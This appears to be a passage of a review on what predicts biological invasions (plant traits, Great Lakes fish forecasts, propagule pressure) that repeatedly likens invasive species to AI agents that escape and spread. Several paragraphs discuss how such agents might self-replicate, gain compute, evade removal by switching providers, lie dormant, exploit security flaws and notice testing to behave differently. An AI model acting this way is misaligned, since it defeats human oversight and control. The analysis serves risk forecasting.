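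*What determines pine naturalization* (2012) put the score to a harder test by examining which of the world's pines people had brought to New Zealand and Great Britain, and which of those had naturalized. Usefulness for forestry best explained which species people brought, while human factors and a matching climate best explained which of them naturalized. The score and the traits behind it explained much less.

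This is consistent with the 1996 result, for which Rejmánek and Richardson deliberately chose species that had had similar opportunities to spread. The later study included both pines that foresters had planted in huge numbers and pines they had hardly tried, and such large differences in opportunity can easily hide the effect of traits. The score helps predict which widely planted pines will spread by themselves, but not which pines will be widely planted.

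### Choosing the comparison group

In 2010 Mark van Kleunen, Ewald Weber and Markus Fischer looked for traits that distinguish invasive plants in general. They combined 117 studies that had measured invasive and non-invasive plants under the same conditions, in greenhouses, gardens or shared field sites. The studies covered 125 invasive and 196 non-invasive species. They sorted the measurements into six groups: physiology (such as photosynthesis rate), leaf area, the share of growth that goes to shoots instead of roots, growth rate, size, and fitness (such as seed production).

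To combine measurements in different units, they used a statistic called Hedges' d:

d = J × (average for the invasive species − average for the non-invasive species) / S

S is the typical spread of values within a species, and J is a correction for small samples. Suppose an invasive plant species averages 120 centimetres in height and a native one averages 100, with a spread of 20 centimetres in each. Then d is 1 before the correction. With ten plants of each species, J is about 0.96, so the corrected d is about 0.96.

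The average d was clearly above zero for all six trait groups, so the invasive plants tended to score higher in every group. No group stood out. This may be because the traits depend on each other. Efficient leaves allow fast growth, which produces large plants, which can make more seed. So we can't tell from this analysis which traits cause invasions and which merely accompany the ones that do.

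The results also varied with the plants used for comparison. In 111 of the 117 studies, invaders were compared with native plants and scored clearly higher on every group of traits except leaf area. Only six studies compared them with introduced plants that had not become invasive, and these showed a clear difference only in size and fitness. The small number of studies could explain this, since a direct test found no significant difference between the two sets of results. Comparing an invader with natives helps show how it might outcompete them, but learning why it spread when other introduced plants did not requires a comparison with those plants.

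Some of the native plants were themselves invasive elsewhere. The invaders had no clear advantage over these plants in any of the six groups of traits, which suggests that successful plants resemble each other wherever they live. Researchers also tend to study the most conspicuous invaders, so they may be measuring what makes a plant common anywhere. Among annual plants in Germany, for example, invaders were stronger competitors than natives only when the invaders were common and the natives rare.

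The same mistake would be easy to make with AI agents. An investigator who compared a fast-spreading agent with the ordinary software on the same machines would mostly learn how agents differ from other software. A better comparison would be with agents that got loose at about the same time and died out, though few people keep records of those.

### Several ways to be invasive

If a single set of traits made plants invasive, invasive plants should resemble each other more than other plants do. *A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability* (Klonner, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 1,402 non-woody plants native to Austria, 305 of which have become invasive elsewhere. The advantage of using one country's native plants is that the invaders and non-invaders have had similar chances to travel.

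The researchers collected 14 characteristics of each plant. Their best statistical model used all but the three about reproduction and explained a moderate share, about 46%, of the variation in which species had become invasive. Part of this may reflect how often people transport a species rather than its ability to invade. The best single predictor was whether a species grows in the lowlands, which explained 29% by itself. Lowland plants may suit the places where newcomers usually arrive, but they also live near people, so their seeds are more likely to end up in a shipment. Similarly, plants that are very common in Austria are more often invasive abroad, probably because more of their seeds leave the country.

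Traits more closely tied to the plant itself were weaker predictors. A preference for nitrogen-rich soils explained 14% and height about 5%. The ability to self-fertilise, which is on Baker's list, had no detectable effect. Klonner and colleagues suggest that this ability may matter mainly in the early stages, when a plant has few potential mates nearby, and that their data covered only species that had passed those stages.

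They then measured how varied the invaders were by comparing them with 1,000 random samples of 305 species from the full list. The invaders were more varied than the random samples, both in the total range of trait combinations and in their average distance from a typical plant. They had expected the invaders to be less varied. The result is strong evidence against a single set of traits that makes plants invasive, but it's compatible with several such sets, each suited to different places.

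In *Getting the Right Traits*, Moravcová, Pyšek and colleagues (2015) identified some traits that may set invasive species apart. They studied 93 non-woody plants that had arrived in the Czech Republic since 1500 and naturalized there, 41 of which had become invasive. They measured many traits that databases usually lack, including how many seeds stuck to wild boar fur when pressed against it. They then used a computer to repeatedly split the species into groups by whichever trait best separated the invasive from the non-invasive ones.

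Height was the first trait used to separate the species. Among plants taller than 0.8 metres, roughly where the upper layer of such vegetation begins, 68% were invasive. Among shorter plants, 90% were invasive if their seeds stuck well to fur and weighed less than 0.08 grams. If their seeds didn't stick well but the plants produced more than about 38,000 of them per square metre, 71% were invasive. Only 10% of the remaining short plants were invasive. These rules misclassified 23% of the species, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

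Height, ease of transport and high fertility can partly substitute for each other. A tall plant can invade without producing many seeds, so someone who looked only at average seed production might miss this.

Which traits help most also depends on the place. Lloret et al. (2005) examined 15 traits in more than 350 alien plants on five Mediterranean islands and found that different traits mattered in different habitats. Height is one of the more consistent advantages found in central Europe, but *Exotic plant species with longer seed bank longevity* reports that in China smaller plants are more likely to become invasive, as are those whose seeds are small and survive for a long time in the soil.

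### Settling in, spreading and dominating

Resembling the native plants might help an introduced plant cope with the local soil and weather, but if it is too similar, it will compete with them for the same light and water. *Similarity of introduced plant species to native ones facilitates naturalization* (Divíšek, Chytrý and colleagues, 2018) argues that similarity and difference both help, but at different stages of invasion.

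The researchers used nearly 25,000 vegetation plots in the Czech Republic, which contained 1,438 native species, 261 that had naturalized without becoming invasive, and 50 invasive ones. For each of six habitats, from forest to wetland, they placed every species in a three-dimensional space defined by height, seed weight and leaf area per unit of leaf mass, then measured its distance from the average native species.

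Species that had naturalized but not spread were about as close to the average as the natives were. Invasive species were 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations further from it than the natives, mostly because they were taller, by an average of 1.2 metres across all habitats. Divíšek and colleagues conclude that a plant has to be similar to the natives to establish itself, but different from them to spread.

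The evidence that invaders are taller is stronger than the evidence for the general rule. Related plants share traits by descent, so ten invaders from one family don't count as ten independent cases. After the researchers corrected for this, invaders were still significantly taller in five of the six habitats, but their overall distance from the average native was no longer significant in any habitat. The pattern in central Europe may just be that invaders are tall.

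"Success" can also mean several things after a plant has started to spread. The recent preprint *Decoupling the dimensions of plant invasion success reveals divergent trait syndromes* (Nunez-Mir, Bradley and Guo) distinguishes three of these meanings for 622 invasive plants in the United States. Local abundance is how often a plant forms dense stands in the areas where it occurs. Habitat breadth is how many of 86 ecological regions it has reached. Range size is how many hexagons it occupies on a map divided into 5,117 equal ones.

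Plants that had spread across many habitats or a large area usually had large native ranges and could tolerate high ground and dry, alkaline soil. Plants that formed dense stands had different traits. The non-woody ones were tall, with large leaves and heavy seeds, which helps them suppress their neighbours. The trees and shrubs tended to tolerate heat and poor conditions. Overall, plants that could reproduce asexually tended to have larger ranges, but among non-woody perennials they tended to be less abundant locally.

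Traits explained 35% of the variation in habitat breadth, 23% in range size and 21% in local abundance. They explained more for woody plants, up to 52% for habitat breadth. Nunez-Mir and colleagues suspect that local dominance depends more on site conditions, such as which competitors are present and how many seeds arrive. But all 622 species were already invasive, so the study can't show what made them invasive.

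In the Austrian data, plants that grow in the lowlands were more likely to become invasive somewhere. Among the American invaders, those that could live at high elevations had spread furthest. Living near people probably helps a plant spread beyond its native range, and coping with mountains helps it occupy more of the new continent.

The same distinction would be useful for AI agents. One agent might take most of the computing power on a single network, while another gets a small foothold on a thousand networks. If the plant results are any guide, the two will need different traits. Power-seeking seems more likely to help an agent dominate a network, while the ability to work in varied conditions seems more likely to help it spread widely.

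### Brain size

Many people expect intelligence to be the trait that matters most in AI agents. The plant studies don't cover it, so the nearest evidence comes from animals. In 2005, the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions of birds to new regions worldwide, including those that failed. Species with large brains for their body size established themselves more often.

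Large brains could be linked to success for other reasons, so Sol and colleagues also looked at behaviour. Ornithologists often publish notes when they see a bird feeding in a new way, such as eating an unfamiliar food. Species with relatively larger brains had more of these reports from their native regions, and the analysis suggested that large brains helped by making birds more inventive. A bird that can work out what to eat in an unfamiliar country is less likely to starve.

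Later studies mostly found the same pattern. In 2008 Sol and other colleagues found it in more than 400 introductions of mammals, even after allowing for how many animals people had released and how varied the species' habitats were. In 2011 Joshua Amiel, Reid Tingley and Richard Shine found it in reptiles and amphibians in six of seven world regions, but not in Australasia. In fish, however, John Drake found in 2007 that establishment was associated with how many eggs a fish produces and how much it cares for its young, but not with brain size.

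These studies are about establishment, and don't show that clever animals spread further or do more harm. Large brains also use a lot of energy, and animals that have them tend to mature slowly and have few young, the opposite of the traits that help a pine. Yet in birds this slower way of life may be an advantage. In 2012 Sol and colleagues analysed more than 2,700 bird introductions and found that successful species generally favoured future breeding over immediate breeding. A bird likely to have many more breeding seasons can lose its first brood while it learns about the new place and still breed later.

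The findings modestly support the idea that general problem-solving ability would help AI agents in unfamiliar conditions. An agent's usual commands may fail at a new provider, and a more capable agent is more likely to find others that work. But agents that run on the same model have much the same ability, so intelligence can't explain why one spreads and another does not. Greater ability also has a drawback, as a large brain does, because a more capable model usually needs more or better chips. A less capable agent may therefore be able to run on many more machines.

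### Traits that recur, and possible counterparts

Some traits recur among invasive species, across different places and kinds of organism, often enough to be worth looking for in AI agents. Heger (2015) describes a comparison of invaders in Australia, which found that both birds and plants tend to be good at living in places that people have altered. The table adds the other main candidates. Their AI counterparts are only suggestions, since nobody has tested them on a population of agents.

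| Trait | Where it recurs | Possible counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Early and frequent reproduction | Pines and other conifers, though successful birds are often slower | A new agent soon starts further agents |
| Many offspring that travel easily | Light seeds in pines; fertile plants and seeds that stick to fur in Moravcová and colleagues | The agent is small and easy to install, and can reach new machines in several ways |
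| Height and large size | Plants generally, and especially the Czech invaders in Divíšek and colleagues; reversed in China | The agent gets scarce computing power or customers before others do |
| Tolerance of varied conditions | Widespread American invaders in Nunez-Mir and colleagues | The agent works with different operating systems, providers and models |
| Success in places people have altered | Austrian plants in Klonner and colleagues; Australian birds and plants in Heger | The agent does well on common, badly maintained systems |
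| Flexible behaviour | Birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians, but not fish | The agent solves unfamiliar problems without help |

Early reproduction is probably the trait that carries over best to AI agents, because its advantage is largely arithmetic. Without limits, a type of agent that doubles every day multiplies 16,384-fold in two weeks, while one that doubles every week multiplies only fourfold. In practice, growth is limited because each new agent needs computing power that someone has to pay for. Fast copying therefore matters most while there is plenty of unused capacity, just as fast growth helps a plant most on bare ground.

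Height is the trait closest to power-seeking, but the comparison is also the weakest. A tall plant shades a shorter one and is hardly shaded in return, so a small advantage in height can be decisive. Most computing power, however, is for sale, and an agent that rents a hundred servers does not usually prevent another from renting one, unless servers are scarce or it can block others' access. Acquiring resources would therefore help an agent multiply, but might do little to hold back its competitors.

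Tolerance of varied conditions is the trait closest to resilience. An agent that can switch to another provider or model could survive being cut off by one of them. But the comparison with plants is limited, because drought and alkaline soil do not respond to the plant, while people trying to remove an agent can watch what it does and change their methods.

Baker's ideal weed may also be more plausible in software than in plants. A plant has to divide a limited supply of energy among its traits, whereas an agent can store instructions for dozens of systems with almost no extra resources and use them only when it needs to. It can also gain a new ability by copying a file. Some trade-offs would remain, such as between a capable model and one that runs on cheap machines, or between copying itself quickly and staying unnoticed. But there are probably fewer, so an agent could combine more of the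 traits in the table than any plant can.

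## Why trait-based predictions have failed

Most of the studies that identified these traits examined past invasions. When Rejmánek and Richardson fitted the pine score, they already knew which of their 24 species were invasive. A forecaster has the harder task of predicting which species will invade before they arrive. A formula that explains past invasions well can still forecast badly, because it may reflect chance features of the species used to build it, or because later invasions happen under different conditions.

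### Twenty-two fish for the Great Lakes

In 2002 the ecologists Cynthia Kolar and David Lodge published an unusually careful forecast of which alien fish would invade the North American Great Lakes. They thought earlier researchers had gone wrong by looking for traits that predict invasion for all species everywhere. They therefore studied only fish in the Great Lakes, and modelled establishment, spread and harm separately.

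The data covered 45 alien fishes that had reached the lakes, of which 24 had established and 21 had failed. They included 13 life-history traits for each fish, 5 habitat needs, 6 aspects of its invasion history, and its uses to people. Discriminant analysis, the method behind the pine score, used only four of these variables. Fish were more likely to establish if they grew relatively fast, tolerated wide ranges of temperature and salinity, and had already invaded somewhere else. The formula classified 87% of the fish correctly. A decision tree, which sorts the fish by one question after another, classified 94% correctly using diet, growth and the lowest temperature a fish can survive.

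Both models did better than labelling every fish a success, which would have been right 53% of the time. But with about 25 characteristics to choose from and only 45 fish, a few characteristics will separate the groups by chance. Kolar and Lodge checked for this by leaving out some of the fish, refitting the model and classifying the ones they had left out. Accuracy fell to 83% for the formula and 82% for the tree, which is still good. However, this check can't show how well the models would classify fish that come from other regions or arrive by other routes.

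The models of spread and harm were based on only the 24 established fishes. Those that spread quickly grew more slowly than the others, even though fast growth had helped fishes establish. Those that people considered a nuisance had smaller eggs and tolerated colder water and a wider range of salinity.

Kolar and Lodge then applied their models to fishes from around the Black and Caspian Seas, a region from which ships had recently brought several invaders in their ballast tanks. Both methods predicted that 22 of these fishes would establish if introduced. Kolar and Lodge expected 16 of the 22 to spread quickly and 5 to become a nuisance as well: the tyulka (a small relative of the herring), the Eurasian minnow, the Black Sea silverside, the European perch and the monkey goby.

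More than twenty years later, at least four of those five had not established. *A Secondary Analysis of Invasion Risk* (2025) reproduces a federal watchlist of species that threaten the Great Lakes but have no established population there. The tyulka, minnow, perch and monkey goby are all on it, along with seven more of the 22. The silverside is not, but the list doesn't cover every candidate, so its absence doesn't show that it has established.

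This doesn't show that the forecast failed, because Kolar and Lodge predicted only what the fish would do if they got in, and the fish's main route has since largely closed. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, attribute 65% of invasions since 1959 to ballast water from ocean-going ships. Canada began requiring these ships to flush their tanks with seawater in 2006, and the United States followed in 2008. According to The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, there were 19 new invaders of all kinds from 1981 to 1993, 26 from 1994 to 2006, and 4 from 2007 to 2019. Other factors may have contributed to the decline, but McGill University, where Ricciardi works, calls the ballast rules the overwhelming primary cause.

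Most of the 22 predictions therefore remain untested. They would have been badly wrong as a forecast of which fish would be living in the lakes by 2025, but that error would have shown little about the fish themselves.

The tench came closest to testing Kolar and Lodge's predictions. They predicted that it would establish itself, spread slowly and do little harm. It reached the region through a Quebec farmer who had imported 30 from Germany, and it now breeds in the St. Lawrence River, which drains the Great Lakes. Great Lakes Now's *Canadian researchers are studying how to help prevent the spread* reports the first capture in Lake Ontario, in October 2018. NRDC's *Keeping an Eye on Tench* points out that a single fish is not a population, and the tench was still on the watchlist in 2025.

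Kolar and Lodge urged caution about their predictions for two Asian species, the black carp and the silver carp. Their models predicted that the black carp would not establish in the lakes, but it feeds mainly on molluscs, which are plentiful there. They also predicted that the silver carp would spread slowly through the lakes and cause little trouble, but it was already spreading fast through the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, where it sometimes hurt boaters by leaping out of the water. The black carp's specialised diet and the silver carp's leaping made them very different from the fish in the data, so the models may not work for them. A model fitted to past AI agents may likewise not work for a new agent with an ability that none of the earlier ones had.

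### Later models of the same lakes

Other researchers have since built models for the Great Lakes that also include failed introductions. In *Predicting invasiveness of species in trade* (2016), Howeth, Gantz and colleagues found that the match between the climate of a fish's native range and that of the Great Lakes predicted whether the fish would become established with 75–81% accuracy. A fish's diet and the number of eggs it produces predicted with similar accuracy whether it would do harm. Climate match depends on the place as well as the fish, so a list of the fish's own traits would not include it.

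A fish species may also fail to establish because people released too few fish, and such a failure is not evidence about its traits. Campbell and Mandrak (2021), in *Context dependence in community composition of functional traits*, therefore counted a failure only if the climate was suitable and official stocking records showed that people had released enough fish. They covered three periods between 1870 and 2010. Traits did matter in this fairer comparison, as they had for widely planted pines. Species that breed early and produce many young were more likely to establish, and predators were more likely to have a large impact.

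Campbell and Mandrak also found that newcomers similar to the fish already in the lake were more likely to establish, while those that differed more from the residents on average had more impact. The Czech plants in Divíšek and colleagues' study showed a comparable pattern, in which similarity helped species establish and difference helped them spread. But a lake's residents change over time. A fish that would have resembled them in 1900 may not resemble today's, so its chances of establishing can change even if its traits stay the same.

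Researchers have been building trait-based models to predict fish invaders in these lakes since 1989. Mandrak reviewed them in *Predicting Fish Invaders Using Trait-Based Models* and found that the choice of statistical method made little difference, but that the important traits varied between models and the results depended on the lake. The models partly agree, since fast growth and early breeding are related and at least one of them recurs across models. Still, managers who relied on different models would have watched for somewhat different fish.

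### Releases that were meant to succeed

Biological control is close to an experiment. Specialists look for an insect that eats a pest, usually in the region the pest came from, and release it, hoping it will establish itself and keep the pest's numbers down. Unlike someone who empties an aquarium into a river, they know what they released and where, and they have a reason to record failures.

Efforts to control pests by releasing insects have had modest results. Seehausen (2021) cites a global analysis of insects released against insect pests, in which only about 10% of introductions controlled the target. A review drawing on 6,158 recorded introductions found few clear links between an insect's traits and its success. Even experts who can choose which species to release, and want it to thrive, often can't predict whether it will.

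An insect can establish and spread without eating enough of the pest to matter, so the 10% doesn't measure how many established. The specialists' own choices may also hide the effect of traits. They favour insects with a narrow diet that look capable of controlling the pest, and if nearly every released insect has a narrow diet, the records can't show whether a narrow diet helps. Similarly, height helped most professional basketball players turn professional, but it is a poor guide to which of them will score most.

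Trait-based predictions have done somewhat better for insects released against weeds. *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds* (Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier assessments that linked better control to the type of insect, how it feeds, and the weed's life history. So knowing about the weed as well as the insect seems to help.

Selection by developers could likewise hide the effect of a trait in AI agents. If every company prefers agents that keep going despite obstacles, nearly all agents that escape will be persistent. Persistence could then help them a great deal without explaining why some survive longer than others.

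### Maps that did not transfer

Other forecasters leave traits aside and ask where a species could live. They work out which temperatures, rainfall and other conditions distinguish the places where it occurs in its native range from their surroundings, then look for similar conditions elsewhere. Ecologists call this species distribution modeling, and managers use the models to decide where to look for an invader.

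In *How Well Do Species Distribution Models Predict Occurrences in Exotic Ranges?*, Nguyen (2021) fitted models to the native ranges of 648 species and then applied them to 1,918 ranges that these species had invaded. Nguyen scored the models by the probability that they rate a randomly chosen place where the species lives higher than a randomly chosen background site. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The models did well in the native ranges, but more than half performed poorly in the invaded ones.

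One likely reason is that a species' native range may cover only part of where it could live. Competitors or a mountain range may keep it out of places with a suitable climate. Once people carry it past those obstacles, it can settle in conditions it never experienced at home, which a model fitted to its native range will have marked as unsuitable.

The models' predictions transferred better for species that live in varied conditions in their native range, and worse for islands and for invaded ranges far from the native one. The models also predicted recent invasions better than older ones, although ecologists usually expect the opposite, since an old invader has had time to fill all the places that suit it. Perhaps new arrivals first settle in places that resemble their native range and only later move into others. Nguyen suggests that the models may be useful early in an invasion, when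 managers most need them.

The test covered only species that had already invaded somewhere, so it measured how well the models locate invaders. The models may be better or worse at telling future invaders from other species.

An AI agent's closest equivalent of a native range is the set of systems its developer runs it on. If an agent works only on those systems, it may be unable to run elsewhere, or nobody may have tried. These two explanations would lead to very different forecasts, and testing the agent on many unfamiliar systems would help show which is right.

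### Failures nobody recorded

A model needs records of failed introductions to distinguish them from successful ones. Kolar and Lodge had records of 21 fishes that failed to establish. *Ecological Risk Assessment of Grass Carp* (Cudmore, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a binational assessment, reports that at least 69 non-native fishes have been introduced to the Great Lakes and about half have established, which leaves roughly 34 failures. The two counts may use different definitions, but Kolar and Lodge's probably missed some failures.

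The failed introductions that went unrecorded probably differ from those that were recorded. If someone tips a few aquarium fish into a harbour and they die in their first winter, nobody will know, whereas a government stocking programme leaves paperwork even when it fails. The recorded failures will therefore include too many fish that were deliberately stocked. Traits that make a fish popular with anglers could then appear to cause failure even if they don't.

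A species recorded as a failed invader may also establish itself later. One study of the Great Lakes listed the western mosquitofish among 34 fishes that had failed to establish, but *A Secondary Analysis of Invasion Risk* mentions a report that the fish is now established in the Wisconsin waters of Lake Michigan.

Unrecorded failures are likely to be at least as big a problem with AI agents as with introduced species. An agent that gets loose and then can't pay for its rented server may leave no trace except an unpaid bill. People will mostly hear about agents that lasted long enough to do something noticeable.

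But AI researchers can produce the missing data on failures themselves. They could start a thousand copies of an agent on a closed network, give each a little money, and record when and why each one stops. Ecologists can run similar experiments with bacteria, as Hu and colleagues did, but they would not repeatedly release tench into Lake Ontario to measure how often the fish die out.

### Traits nobody measured

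Kolar and Lodge found enough data for only 66 of the 110 fishes they wanted to assess, so they made no forecast for the other 44. Lake Scientist's *Updated Invasion Risk Assessment For Ponto-Caspian Fishes To The Great Lakes* describes a later study that followed the same approach but filled some of the gaps from untranslated European literature, most of it in Russian.

The gaps for plants are much larger. *Gaps in global alien plant trait data and how to fill them* (Grenié, Bruelheide and colleagues) combined the four largest databases of plant traits into one table, with a row for each of 14,539 alien plant species and a column for each of 2,764 traits. Only 1.5% of the cells contained data. Even for the 200 most frequently measured traits, only 17.3% did.

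The 1.5% overstates the problem, because nobody needs thousands of traits to make a forecast. A fairer figure may be the 27% of species that had data for all three of the most widely used traits (height, seed mass and leaf weight per unit area). The gaps also aren't random, which is a more serious problem. Researchers have recorded more traits for widespread and invasive species, and for trees, than for other alien plants, and know less about plants in the tropics. A model built from such data is based mainly on species that have already attracted attention, but forecasters need it for species that haven't.

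This should be less of a problem with AI agents. Anyone who has a copy of an agent can measure its size, running cost and speed in an afternoon. But people will probably test popular models from large companies much more thoroughly than the many modified versions of downloadable models. They may also measure the wrong things. For example, a test of how well an agent fixes software bugs doesn't measure how long it would keep running if nobody paid for it.

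### The same species in another place

Weil, Habrant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can macroevolution inform contemporary invasion potential?* that the same invader can become abundant in one region and stay rare in another, and that species succeed in different ways. Researchers have attributed the spread of Russian olive to good dispersal and a tolerance of many habitats, and that of garlic mustard to chemicals that harm its competitors. Researchers who analyzed the two plants together might conclude that none of these traits matters much.

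Whether a trait predicts invasion can depend on how researchers measure success. Two studies of flowering plants reached opposite conclusions about whether families that produce new species quickly make better invaders. Weil and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each study was right by its own measure. A smaller share of the species in these families establish abroad, but those that do tend to establish in more regions.

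A correct risk assessment may also go out of date within a few decades because the place changes, even if nothing about the species does. *A Secondary Analysis of Invasion Risk* compares the temperature needs of 94 watchlist species with the temperatures expected in the Great Lakes by 2050. The risk of establishment would rise for 46% of the species and fall for 7%.

A forecast about AI agents might be out of date within months. An agent's prospects could change when a cloud provider starts asking new customers for identification, when the price of computing power falls, or when someone fixes a common security flaw. However, researchers can run the same agent many times, changing one condition at a time, to find out which conditions its success depends on. The main difficulty is that a capable agent, unlike a fish, may notice it is being tested and behave differently.

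### Slow starts

Some species seem harmless for decades. People first caught grass carp, another Asian species, in the Great Lakes basin in the early 1980s. Fishermen on Lake Erie kept reporting them, but according to IAGLR, an association of Great Lakes researchers, people assumed these were sterile fish, which are sold to control water weeds, that had escaped from ponds. *On the importance of ichthyoplankton monitoring for invasive grass carp control* (2026) reports that in 2012 researchers identified young, fertile grass carp from a river that flows into Lake Erie, and in 2015 they found fertilised eggs there. Anyone building a model in 2000 would have had good reason to count grass carp as a species that had failed to establish itself.

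The tench took less time. Avlijaš, Ricciardi and Mandrak trace its spread in *Eurasian tench (Tinca tinca)*. It probably escaped from the farmer's ponds in 1991, was breeding in the nearby Richelieu River by 2000, and had reached the St. Lawrence by 2006. Commercial fishermen in a monitoring programme on one of the river's lakes caught none in the first two years, 2007 and 2008, but their catches then grew exponentially.

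Steady doubling may explain part of such a delay. If 30 fish doubled in number every year, there would be about 1,000 after five years and 30,000 after ten. A thousand fish are easy to miss in a large river, so the population could grow at the same rate throughout and still seem to start growing suddenly. Other delays end because something changes, which may be why the harlequin ladybird became invasive after seventy years.

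With AI agents, the arithmetical delay could be very short, because an agent might copy itself in minutes or hours. But a delay that ends with a change in conditions could still last years. An agent might survive in small numbers until computing power becomes cheaper, or until somebody connects its old software to a better model. A stored copy can also lie dormant without using any resources, like a seed in the soil. Rerunning the agent helps less with this second kind of delay, because researchers can only guess at the conditions it will meet in a few years.

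### Booms that collapse

An invader can also appear to succeed and then disappear. In the 1890s the US Fish Commission stocked tench across the country and sent them to people who applied for them. Avlijaš and colleagues report that tench now survive at only a fraction of the places where they were once recorded as established. A researcher studying American fish in 1900 would have counted tench among the most successful newcomers.

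The same has happened with algae and birds. Eight of the nine algae on the Great Lakes watchlist are there because they once survived the winter and reproduced in the lakes, but then died out. Florida's budgerigars followed a similar course. If researchers count such species as successes, their models will identify the traits that produce a boom, which may not be the traits that help a population last.

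AI agents seem especially prone to spreading and then collapsing. A type of agent that spreads through one security flaw may do very well until someone fixes it, and because its copies share weaknesses, most of them may stop at about the same time. A forecast that an agent will "spread" is therefore too vague to check. It should include a date and the number of copies that will still be running then.

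### Forecasts that came true

Some forecasts have been very good. In 1980 the Canadian government hired consultants to find out what was living in ships' ballast water. The consultants found live mussel larvae in ships from Europe and predicted that the zebra mussel would establish in North America. Officials apparently took little notice. The mussel turned up in the Great Lakes in 1988 and became one of the lakes' most notorious invaders.

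Horizon scanning is a more organised way of making such forecasts. Experts draw up a long list of species that might arrive, score each one, and debate the scores until they agree on a ranking. One such group ranked the species most likely to threaten wildlife in Britain over the following ten years, and put the quagga mussel, a relative of the zebra mussel, at the top. The quagga mussel appeared in a river near London in 2014, the year the group published its list. The Asian hornet, also on the list, followed in 2016.

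Long lists make this kind of success easier because almost any new arrival could be on them. The federal watchlist for the Great Lakes has 97 species, and a recent horizon scan found another 667 that might qualify. Judging a list fairly also requires counting the listed species that never arrived and the arrivals that weren't listed.

The tench forecast was more specific. In October 2017 Avlijaš and colleagues called the fish an imminent threat to the Great Lakes, and a year later someone caught one in Lake Ontario. They had used climate models and a 49-item questionnaire that scores a species' biology and history. But they also knew that the fish was moving up the St. Lawrence, with only one set of locks between its furthest known position and the lake.

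For the zebra mussel, the quagga mussel and the tench, the forecasters knew that the species was already on its way or living close by. The consultants had found larvae in the ships, and the quagga mussel was already in the Netherlands. Traits can help narrow down the candidates, but a forecast seems to need information about routes and recent movements to be precise enough to act on.

The equivalent for AI agents would be tracking which models anyone can download, which agents already have money and little supervision, and what similar agents have done elsewhere. AI forecasters can also find out whether they are right much sooner than Kolar and Lodge, who have been waiting since 2002. They can write down how long they expect an agent to last on a closed network, run several hundred copies of it, and compare the results with their prediction within weeks.

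## How the number released changes the outcome

Differences in how many individuals people release can decide which species establish themselves, whatever their traits. For example, a Quebec farmer imported 30 tench, while foresters planted some pine species in huge numbers and hardly tried others. Ecologists measure these differences as propagule pressure, which combines the number of individuals in each release with the number of releases. Some ecologists think researchers should rule out propagule pressure as the explanation for an invasion before they credit any trait.

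### Many small chances

Suppose that each release of a species has a probability p of founding a lasting population, and that the releases don't affect each other. All n releases then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a species has a 2% chance of establishing itself each time it is released, its chance of doing so at least once is just over half after 35 releases and about 87% after 100. A species with a 20% chance per release is ten times better at establishing itself, but if people release it only once, the weaker species overtakes it at the twelfth release. Someone who saw only the results might then credit the weaker species' success to traits such as its seeds or diet rather than to the number of releases.

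The formula exaggerates the effect of repetition if all the releases face the same obstacle. Suppose the chance is 2% because the species always succeeds in one place in fifty and always fails in the others. A hundred releases in one randomly chosen place then have, together, the same 2% chance of success as a single release. Real introductions probably fall between this case and the one the formula assumes, but the place does matter. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* (Moulton and Cropper, 2014) covers 13 species of perching birds that people released in New Zealand, Australia and the United States during the nineteenth century. The same species had significantly different success rates in the three countries.

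### Flowers and cage birds

In *Propagule pressure*, Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006) argue for ruling out the effect of numbers before crediting a species' traits. They reviewed 79 studies that compared successful invaders with other species. Of 13 characteristics, including body size, growth rate and tolerance of harsh conditions, only three were consistently linked with success. When they added studies of which habitats are easiest to invade, success rose with propagule pressure in 55 of the 64 comparisons that considered it and fell in none. The comparison between propagule pressure and the other characteristics was somewhat uneven, since several of the 13 appeared in too few studies for a proper test.

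Their other, stronger argument is that people don't choose at random which species to move, so a trait that appeals to people can look like one that helps a species invade. Colautti and colleagues call this propagule bias. For example, the flowering rush, a waterside plant, has two forms around the Great Lakes. The form with larger flowers seems to be more widespread because people introduced it more often. Its flowers can hardly have helped it spread by attracting insects, since it produces very few viable seeds.

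Gardening and trade could create many such false leads. Colautti and colleagues cite an estimate that people introduced well over half of the alien plants in the United States on purpose. Buyers and nurseries like plants that are easy to grow, and these tend to grow fast, mature early and tolerate many conditions. Ecologists have proposed the same traits as marks of a good invader. The bird trade has moved species on a similar scale. BirdGuides' *Mapping movements of alien bird species* reports 935 bird introductions between 1983 and 2000, more than between 1500 and 1903. It links the growth since 1950 to the trade in cage birds.

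This bias is at least as strong for AI agents, because people chose where nearly all of them run. Customers like agents that are cheap, friendly and easy to install, so there are more of those. Most of the agents that later turn up on other people's servers could therefore be friendly even if friendliness didn't help them get there.

*The more you introduce the more you get* (2009) distinguishes propagule pressure, the number of individuals that people release, from colonization pressure, the number of species they release in a place. A place that receives more species should end up with more established ones. Publishing a model's weights may raise both pressures, because it lets people run more copies and make many modified versions. One of those versions might do well in conditions that would stop the original.

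### How large the effect is

The best estimate comes from *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018), which combined 96 estimates of the link between propagule pressure and establishment from 56 studies. The average effect was 0.47 (95% range 0.34 to 0.59) on a scale used for combining correlations, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. The effect was about as strong in studies that used indirect measures, such as the number of nineteenth-century plant catalogues that sold a species, or how common a bird was in Taiwan's markets.

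Eleven of the studies were experiments that provided raw data, so Cassey and colleagues could estimate how the chance of establishment changed with the number released. Each tenfold increase in that number multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (range 7.0 to 18.5). If 10 animals had a 25% chance, for example, 100 would have about a 79% chance. Most of the change happened between 10 and 100 individuals. Above 100, the chance was already close to its maximum, so releasing more added little. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* describes a similar limit in a computer model of a plant community, where raising the number of arrivals to 100 a year produced no additional invasions.

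Small groups sometimes establish populations, but perhaps less often than the literature suggests. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed* examines 23 reports of bird populations established from fewer than 30 birds, and finds strong support for only two. One is the canary population on the Pacific island of Midway, where people released 11 to 14 birds in 1910. They had removed the island's cats beforehand, and they fed the canaries for years.

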